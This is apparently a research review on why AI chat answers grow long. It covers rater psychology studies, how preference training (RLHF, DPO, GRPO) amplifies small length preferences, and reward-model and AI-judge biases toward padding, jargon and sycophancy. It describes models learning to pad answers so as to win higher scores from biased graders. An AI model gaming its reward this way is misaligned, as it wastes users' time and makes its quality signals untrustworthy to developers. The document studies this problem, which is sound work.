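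The 120 students in the main experiment read an interview with someone who opposed environmental preservation. A week or two earlier, they had listed facts they knew about the subject and relevant things they had done. Wood and colleagues used these lists as a rough measure of the students' knowledge. The table shows the students' opinions after reading, on a scale from 1 to 15, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement with the speaker.

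| Reader's knowledge | Strong arguments, long | Strong arguments, short | Weak arguments, long | Weak arguments, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

The long version moved the opinions of the least knowledgeable readers about 1.5 points further than the short one. Length made almost no difference to the most knowledgeable readers, who found strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience that strong cases tend to be long, and then treat length as a sign of strength.

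The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The overall test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not statistically significant. Length also had no significant effect on students' ratings of the message's strength, care and fairness, and rating the message is closer to what a rater of chat answers does. Length slightly raised their ratings of the speaker's expertise.

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reports an earlier experiment with nearly the opposite result. Readers who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. Readers who expected to discuss something else were swayed by whether they liked the speaker, and the number of arguments made no difference to them. The careful readers may have found more good reasons in the longer message, so a preference for length can come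 from close reading as well as careless reading.

Paid raters often have little time for close reading. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had crowdworkers score chatbot answers from 1 to 5, two at a time. The workers earned 30 pence a pair, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, according to the paper's appendix. That works out at less than 85 seconds to read both answers and the prompt, which sometimes contained a whole news article.

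A separate group of crowdworkers checked 900 of these answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request lowered it much less, perhaps because a rater can see a refusal at a glance but has to look for a false statement. The scores followed the errors more closely when raters had checked for errors themselves before scoring, so part of the problem may be what raters think to look for.

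### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

People may also like extra text for its own sake. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were sound and others were circular, and some versions also included a mention of the brain that was irrelevant to the reasoning.

The study's abstract, quoted in The New Atlantis, reports that non-experts found explanations with irrelevant neuroscience more satisfying. Yale Alumni Magazine's *If it sounds like neuroscience it must be true* adds that the neuroscience made good explanations only slightly more believable, but circular ones far more so. It did not sway people with advanced training in cognitive science.

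Adding a sentence about the brain also makes an explanation longer, so either the length or the neuroscience could have produced the effect. A follow-up, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested both with 322 people. Length and irrelevant neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying to them. An AI answer padded with technical background might get higher ratings for both reasons.

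Only some additions raise readers' ratings. In four experiments with 385 students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that superfluous neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and circular explanations, but pictures of brain scans had no further effect. Oppenheimer found that needlessly long words lowered readers' opinions of an author. The results may differ because the long words made the whole text harder to read, whereas an irrelevant sentence leaves the rest as clear as before.

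### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether length affects how much people trust AI answers. In their second experiment, 179 people saw answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o gave to exam or trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence level.

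Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but couldn't make the answers more accurate, because the models had chosen them before writing the explanations. The results were 25 times more probable if long and short explanations affected confidence differently than if they affected it equally. There was even stronger evidence that short explanations made people more confident than the nine-word replies did.

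The extra text did not seem to help people recognize correct answers, which would have justified their greater confidence. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word replies, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference between the two.

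The long explanations reflect ordinary use well because the researchers gave the models no instruction about length. The extra text wasn't necessarily padding, since a reader who knew the subject might have found a mistake in it, but these participants mostly didn't know the subjects. When they rejected a model's answer to an exam question, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. This fits the finding that length persuaded the readers who knew least. The models are also old, and the experiment measured trust rather than preference.

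A confident tone has a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or assertively, then compared crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful checks. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors by about 5 percentage points in cautious answers, 16 in ordinary ones and 22 in assertive ones. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although better answers may sound more assertive. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for confidence.

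Hosking and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to the answers' verbose, chatty style.

### Why rating an answer differs from using it

Raters can also have good reasons to favour longer answers. They usually didn't ask the question themselves, so they have to guess what the asker knows. Hosking and colleagues, for example, told their raters to imagine that they had sent the prompt and to say how happy they would be with each answer. When raters don't know which details the asker needs, it is sensible to choose the answer with more detail.

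A rater comparing two answers can notice omissions more easily than a user who receives only one. If one answer mentions an exception and the other doesn't, the rater can see what the second one lacks. The rater also has to read both answers, so choosing the shorter one saves no time.

A rater judging a finished answer can't ask a follow-up question as a user can. Imagine that someone asks how to clear an error on a boiler. The short answer says to hold the reset button for five seconds. The long one adds 100 words on what to do if that fails, and they take 25 seconds to read. Suppose the reset fails for one user in five, who then spends 40 seconds asking for more help and 25 seconds reading it. On average, the short answer takes users 13 extra seconds, compared with 25 for the long one.

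The shorter answer is therefore better for users on average, but a careful rater could easily prefer the longer one because it covers a problem the other leaves out. The rater isn't resetting a boiler, so they won't find out whether the extra advice was necessary.

People can favour longer answers even when they asked the question themselves. Arena's voters write their own prompts, and longer answers still tended to win before the site controlled for style. But those voters also see two answers side by side and can vote without acting on either. No experiment described here varies these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes to the preference for length.

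### When longer answers stop winning

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared people's preference for length with an AI judge's. They collected answers from 30 models to questions about health, finance and local culture in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers on a smartphone, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened for both when the gap was over 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspected that the longest answers contained gibberish, since many of the models were poor at the languages tested.

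These figures don't control for quality, so they show a correlation rather than a length bias. After reading some of the results, Watts and colleagues thought people preferred friendly answers that explained things with examples, which can make an answer more useful as well as longer. People were also more careful than GPT-4 when both answers contained made-up information, choosing a winner 53% of the time compared with 87%. The models are more than two years old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

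Hosking and colleagues found a similar limit in English. Their raters scored longer answers higher until repetition became a problem, and then scores fell. People can also prefer shorter text when someone has edited it well, as they did with Stiennon and colleagues' shortened summaries.

Raters seem to penalize padding when they notice it, and some styles seem to make it harder to notice. Compared with Hosking and colleagues' own checks, crowdworkers underestimated how often answers repeated themselves by about 2 percentage points for ordinary answers, about 9 for assertive answers, and about 12 for answers in complex language. An answer that repeats its main point in new technical terms may therefore escape the penalty that obvious repetition would receive.

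Directly comparing explanations can help people look past such additions. In the second study of the neuroscience follow-up, 255 people compared good explanations with bad ones and could generally tell them apart. Side-by-side rating may therefore help people judge the reasoning better, though it also draws attention to omissions.

### Ratings compared with behaviour

If longer answers were better, people should also do better with them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions. Each answer came with a step-by-step explanation, and seven had a wrong conclusion. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant would judge an answer correctly.

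| Length of the AI's answer | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 80% |

People caught the most mistakes in medium-length answers, but this is weak evidence for an ideal length. Only seven answers were wrong, an average of two or three at each length. Each answer was to a different question, so the medium-length ones may have contained more obvious mistakes. The uncertainty ranges also overlap, and even the longest answer had only 150 words, which is short for a chatbot.

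What people like can differ from what helps them. In a note-taking experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited by Friedman and colleagues, people preferred more help from AI because it took less effort, but they scored better on a test after getting a moderate amount. The experiment varied the amount of help rather than the length of an answer.

In a much larger study, *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) examined more than 84,000 real conversations about finance and health from July to October 2025, which users of ChatGPT and Gemini had agreed to share. To find signs of difficulty, they looked for users who repeated or rephrased an earlier request, and for users who asked for clarification because a reply had confused them, as in "I don't get your answer".

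Users repeated themselves less when replies were longer. In both subjects, each additional word was associated with about 0.3% lower odds of repetition, or about a quarter lower over 100 words. We would expect the opposite if extra length mostly confused people or hid the answer. The result fits the idea that people want longer answers partly because short ones leave things out.

For clarification in finance, length alone had no significant effect. Its effect depended on the reply's density, which Wang and colleagues measured as the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words. Longer replies were associated with less confusion when density was low and more confusion when it was high. Confusion also rose with length in replies that scored as easy to read, so simple sentences don't guarantee that a long answer is easy to follow.

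How often users repeated themselves or asked for clarification also varied with what they wanted. People looking up a simple fact were less likely to do either. In conversations where people were trying to learn about finance, the odds of users repeating themselves were 1.8 times as high as in other conversations, and the odds of their asking for clarification were about 2.6 times as high. A learner may need an explanation that someone checking an interest rate would skip.

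The study was observational, so it can't show that longer replies prevented repetition. Wang and colleagues controlled for the topic, the user's purpose, the chatbot and the wording of the prompts, but not for the number of prompts in a conversation. Someone who sends many quick questions may get short replies and also have more chances to repeat a request, which could produce the same pattern. They also measured length only over the replies before the first repetition, or over the whole conversation if there was none. If replies tend to grow longer as a conversation goes on, conversations without repetition would have a higher average length for that reason alone.

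Users may repeat a question or ask what a reply meant when they have difficulty, but neither sign detects padding that only wastes time. A user who reads three unnecessary paragraphs, finds the answer and leaves has no reason to do either, so in these data that conversation would look the same as one in which every sentence was useful.

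## How preference training makes answers longer

A slight preference for longer answers in the training data can make a model's answers much longer. In conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless models, the answers raters chose averaged 79.6 tokens and the ones they rejected averaged 75.7. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on these pairs, and its answers came out about twice as long. The four-token gap can't explain that by itself, so the training must have amplified the preference for length.

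### How a small advantage adds up

An invented example shows the simplest way this can happen. Suppose a grader scores each answer as

$$s = q + 0.2\,\ell$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality and $\ell$ is its length, both in standard deviations from the average and unrelated to each other. Length accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. Given two answers at random, this grader picks the longer one 56% of the time.

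Suppose the system uses best-of-n with 16 answers. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between length and score is $0.2/\sqrt{1.04}$, or about 0.196, so the winning answer is on average 0.196 × 1.77 = 0.35 standard deviations longer than a typical one. If the model's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the winning answer is on average 21 words longer.

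If the developer trains the model to write like the winning answers and repeats the process, each round increases length by another 0.35 standard deviations, provided the answers keep varying as much. After five rounds the average answer has about 304 words, longer than 96% of the answers the model wrote at the start. The developer may not notice a problem, because quality is rising too. The first round raises quality by 1.73 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 if the grader had ignored length.

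Length matters much more when the answers are about equally good. Suppose the question is so easy that the 16 answers vary only a fifth as much in quality. Quality and length then affect the score equally, and the winning answer is 1.25 standard deviations longer than average. This may be one reason models pad their answers to simple factual questions.

In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this growth in length, but its effect depends on the size of the reward model's scores. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different chat models. A test that checks only the rankings can't show how much longer the answers will get.

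### How much of the reward came from length

Early studies of RLHF noticed that it lengthened answers but mostly treated this as a side effect of the algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human raters' choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by users' votes. RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which a model wrote the worse reply after being told, for example, to be unhelpful.

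To separate the effect of length from other improvements, researchers sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each group. Answers in the same group are about equally long, so an improvement within a group can't come from length. The rest of the improvement came from answers getting longer and moving into higher groups.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
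|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the data where the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between the reward model's score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In WebGPT, raters chose the longer answer about as often as in the invented example, but the correlation between the reward model's score and answer length was 0.72 instead of 0.2. Much of the exaggeration therefore happened before RLHF began, while the reward model was learning from the raters' choices.

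To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair of answers through the reward model's training. For most pairs, the model never became confident about which answer the rater had chosen. When it did, it usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the rater had chosen the shorter one. The reward model predicted only 61.5% of WebGPT choices correctly. When a model can't learn most of what decided the raters' choices, much of what it does learn is an easy pattern like length.

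In WebGPT, removing preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so longer answers winning more often can't be the whole cause.

The shares in the last row of the table don't show how much of the new text was padding. In WebGPT, few answers from before and after training were similar in length, which makes the 2% less reliable. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, more answers were similar in length and the share was 15%. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, which probably explains why length contributed least there.

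RLHF added both useful and useless material to individual answers. Asked which mixture a magnet can separate, one model chose paper cups and plastic cups before RLHF. After RLHF, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then discussed each wrong option. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the same model gave one sentence about muscle memory before RLHF. After RLHF, it wrote seven sentences, including material on medical conditions and lifestyle changes and a closing summary.

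### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, where $L$ is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

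| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did about as well as a token count. Rewarding length must have changed something about the answers besides their length, because the judges' preference for longer answers doesn't explain all the results. In WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time.

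Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model was responsible. The easiest way to write more is to repeat oneself, but the penalty discourages repetition because it is very unlike the starting model's answers, so the model has to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, answers in WebGPT and RLCD grew to more than 160 tokens, but their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. A reward for length can therefore improve answers for a while, at least according to AI judges.

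Preference training doesn't always lengthen answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on raters' choices of the more harmless answer. Its scores fell slightly as length rose, with a correlation of about −0.3, and RLHF with this reward model didn't make answers longer. A short refusal is often harmless, so these raters had less reason to choose long answers.

### Growth that a fixed test does not predict

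Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same tendency with different models. When they scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's conversations, longer answers tended to score higher. They then measured this correlation for three models and trained each with RLHF.

| Starting model | Correlation between score and length | Growth in average length after RLHF |
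|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 2% |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 7% |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 34% |

Answer length grew most for the model with the weakest correlation. Three models are too few to show that a weak correlation causes more growth, but the table is a reason not to forecast growth from a correlation measured on existing answers.

Shen and colleagues also trained models to write summaries, with and without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without it, the summaries were more than four times as long. GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time, so the extra length no longer helped, even with an AI judge.

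### Why DPO has the same effect

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still made answers longer in all three of Singhal and colleagues' settings. The average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens, from 203 to 248, and from 59 to 68. Each increase was smaller than with RLHF.

Part of the reason is in the way DPO scores an answer. It compares the probability the model now gives the answer with the probability the starting model gave it. A model writes one token at a time, so the score is a sum over tokens:

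$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token in both becomes 1% more probable. The chosen answer's score rises twice as much as the rejected one's. This lowers the DPO loss, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

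*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) concludes that DPO encourages verbosity whenever the chosen answers are systematically longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that pairs in which the shorter answer won don't cancel this out, because when training makes the long rejected answer less likely, the lost probability could go to another long answer instead of the short one.

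Park and colleagues found a further cause, a length bias in the scoring rule that DPO had taught the model. The scores had little or no relation to length for answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in scores for the new, longer answers that the trained model wrote.

Within the first tenth of the first pass through Anthropic's data, answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked at that point, but answers kept getting longer. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned to write more, which raised its win rate, but failed to learn subtler differences between good and bad answers. They tested only one model size, 2.8 billion parameters.

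Repeating DPO can strengthen the bias, as in the invented example. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a method in which a DPO-trained model scores its own new answers, and those scores determine the pairs for the next round. The higher-scoring answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the others, so the second round would begin with a much stronger preference for length than people's choices usually contain.

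Preference training can make answers better as well as longer. Hu, Song and colleagues tested Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after DPO. The training raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the usual reference answers, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references of similar length. Length therefore accounted for only about a sixth to a third of the gain.

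### Jargon, vagueness and other features

Reward models can overvalue other features besides length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, using the RATE method's double rewriting so that the versions differed mainly in that feature. In an example about exercise, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

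Three people judged each of the 100 pairs, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the questions were about research on language processing, so three of the paper's authors did the judging. Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork. They used two measures:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

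For pair $i$, $m_i$ is 1 if the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $h_i$ is 1 if the human majority prefers that version and 0 if it doesn't. Skew is the fraction of pairs where $m_i = 1$, and miscalibration is the fraction where $m_i \neq h_i$. A high skew isn't necessarily a fault, because people may prefer the feature too. The reward models preferred structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred them about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs.

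The gap between reward models and people was much wider for length and jargon. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For the jargon version, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Miscalibration was over 50% for both jargon and vagueness, so choosing at random would have matched people's choices at least as often. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five features.

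Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with being preferred. The average correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for a reward model's. When two answers differed mainly in one feature, people tended slightly to choose the answer with less of it, while the reward model tended to score the answer with more of it higher.

To find where the reward models had learned to prefer jargon and structure, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. When only one was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. They conclude that reward models may turn such small imbalances into much stronger preferences.

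A slightly different explanation fits the jargon results better. The reward models chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, while 54.4% of the winning answers in the training data contained jargon, so the models didn't exaggerate that figure. In ordinary data, technical terms often appear in answers by people who know the subject, and a rater may choose such an answer for its accuracy. When the rewritten pairs separated jargon from expertise, people mostly rejected the jargon, but the reward models still gave it some credit for the expertise that usually accompanies it.

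### Training pairs in which the biased answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs from the original data in which neither answer showed the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer over the altered one. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

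| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The extra pairs helped much more with jargon than with length. The reward models chose longer answers less often after the training, but may not have agreed with people any more than before. In a version trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, the preference for jargon fell to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%, but the preference for length fell only to 45.2%, well above people's 33.7%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

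The result on length may be weak partly because people didn't agree about it. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Length had the lowest agreement, 71.9%. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, although the comparison is rough because the raters could also declare a tie. A reward model can't closely match a majority that would probably change with three different raters. The extra words in a longer version may also have been useful in some pairs and padding in others, whereas people disliked jargon fairly consistently.

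The extra pairs may also have limited what the models could learn, because the padded answer was always a rewrite of one that had already lost. A reward model could therefore pick the right winner by quality alone, without learning that padding is bad. Pairing a good answer with a padded copy of itself would teach this more directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't train a chat model with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show whether the chat model's answers would have become shorter.

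### Causes other than graders

A model's answers have a typical length before any grader scores them. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the starting models averaged 59, 100 and 203 tokens, depending partly on the examples they had learned to imitate. A model trained to imitate padded examples will learn to pad even if the later grader is unbiased.

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Mistral added long worked-out reasoning to its fine-tuning examples so that its chat models would reason at greater length. The more it added, the better the models did on science and mathematics tests. But the chat answers also began to include internal monologue, excessive reflection and backtracking, which Mistral considered unnatural for a general chat model. In one example, the model solves a problem about number bases, then writes "Wait, but let's check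 another way" and starts again.

The observation shows that fine-tuning examples can lengthen answers even when no grader prefers longer ones. It is less clear how much this matters for everyday chat, because *Ministral 3* doesn't report how much longer the answers became or how often the problem occurred. The example is also a mathematics problem, where some readers would want to see the working.

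Mistral used preference training to reduce endless repetition in some models. The developers automatically made any answer that got stuck in a loop the loser in its pair. Preference training can therefore shorten answers when the comparisons penalize a fault that is easy to detect, but a closing summary is much harder to detect automatically than an endless loop.

The training algorithm can also favour length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a study by Liu and colleagues that found this bias in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each prompt, then rewards or penalizes each answer based on how it compares with the group's average. The original version divides that reward or penalty by the number of tokens in the answer, so long wrong answers are discouraged less per token than short ones.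 A penalty of 1 becomes 0.01 per token for a 100-token answer, but only 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer.

Among correct answers, the bias favors shorter ones because they get more reward per token, so it mainly lengthens incorrect answers. Liu and colleagues studied it in training with automatically checkable rewards, where much of the text may be hidden reasoning, so the effect on the answers users see could be smaller. The bias may have contributed to cases like Amazon's Rufus-Air, whose developers noticed answers getting longer before they began RLHF.

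These causes can add to one another. Fine-tuning on long examples makes a model produce more long answers, so a grader with even a slight bias toward length has more of them to choose from.

### Which results hold for recent models

Training still makes answers longer in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode off, using GRPO and a leading open reward model, then tested them on two sets of chat questions.

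| Model | Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |

Answers at least doubled in length each time. Scores mostly rose too, but the extra text wasn't necessary for that. When Li and colleagues trained the larger model with a reduced reward for longer answers, it scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers averaging only 1,178 tokens. These models are small and date from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest current ones.

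The evidence that reward models prefer padding has become more mixed. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. It paired a wrong answer with a correct one for each problem, then padded the correct answer from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model did no better than chance on the original pairs but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to avoid a preference for verbosity.

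The five included the same Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used. Extra words add very little to a finished arithmetic solution but may add new points to an open-ended chat answer, so a reward model could penalize them in arithmetic and reward them in chat. A reward model that passes a test for padding on one kind of question may therefore still help make answers longer on another.

The evidence on DPO is older and comes mainly from models released in 2023. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains the effect but doesn't test it on newer models. For the Ministral 3 models, Mistral used a version of DPO in which a reward model compares two new answers from the model being trained. This should reduce the problem Park and colleagues found with unfamiliar text, but the comparisons are still subject to the reward model's biases.

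Li and colleagues didn't repeat Singhal and colleagues' test of rewarding length alone, so their results don't show whether a modern reward model would do better than a token count.

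## Whether AI judges reward padding

If an AI judge rewards padding, a model trained on its scores could learn to pad, and the judge could then rate the padded answers as an improvement. Results from 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether current judges reward padding.

### Early tests

Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether judges reward repetition. They had GPT-4 reword the numbered lists in 23 answers without adding information, then inserted the reworded items before the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, while GPT-4 failed on two.

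GPT-4 still favoured longer answers when the extra text wasn't simple repetition. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. Chiang and Lee (2024) reported a more serious fault in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, where a judge preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones. Models in that study often did calculations that the questions didn't require.

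These judges are obsolete, but the contrast between the tests is still useful. A judge can detect a repeated list just by reading the answer, but it can identify an unnecessary calculation only by working out what the question requires.

### Four results from 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011, and all but three were below 0.005. They suggest that verbosity bias has become a much smaller practical concern, but warn that they used only one rubric and one way of measuring the bias.

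In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 50 short answers to add elaboration but no new facts, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178. Five judges then compared each rewrite with the original. A judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chose the longer. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer.

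Soumik also tested the judges on 25 pairs in which the extra text was useful. Each pair contained a full answer, averaging 485 words, and a copy cut to about 40% of that length. All five judges chose the full answer at least 88% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 always did. So although Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise answers in the first test, it does not prefer short answers in general.

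In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of padding. They wrote pairs of answers with the same factual statements, but in one answer they added an authoritative-sounding but uninformative clause to each statement. An invented example is "a point that specialists have long recognised". GPT-4o mini chose the elaborated answer every time. When the extra text was obvious filler, it marked the longer answer down.

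For the benchmark *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checking facts where necessary and explaining their choices. Ten of the twelve AI judges favoured longer answers more often than the annotators did, by amounts that depended on the language and on which quality was being judged.

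### Whether different models explain the conflict

The judges differ from one another, but this can't explain why Norman and colleagues found almost no bias and Soumik found a lot, because all five of Soumik's judges were also among Norman and colleagues' 21. The table shows the correlation from the larger study beside Soumik's scores for three ways of prompting the judge.

| Judge | Correlation with length | Score, plain prompt | Score, step-by-step prompt | Score, combined prompt |
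|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The two judges with the highest correlations are the two that showed no preference for longer answers under the plain prompt. This suggests that the two studies measured different tendencies, since otherwise the judges should come in roughly the same order in both.

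*PRIMEAPE* gives evidence for the same conclusion. Ten of its twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than people did. Four of the twelve (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini) were also among the 21, and at least two of those four must be among the ten.

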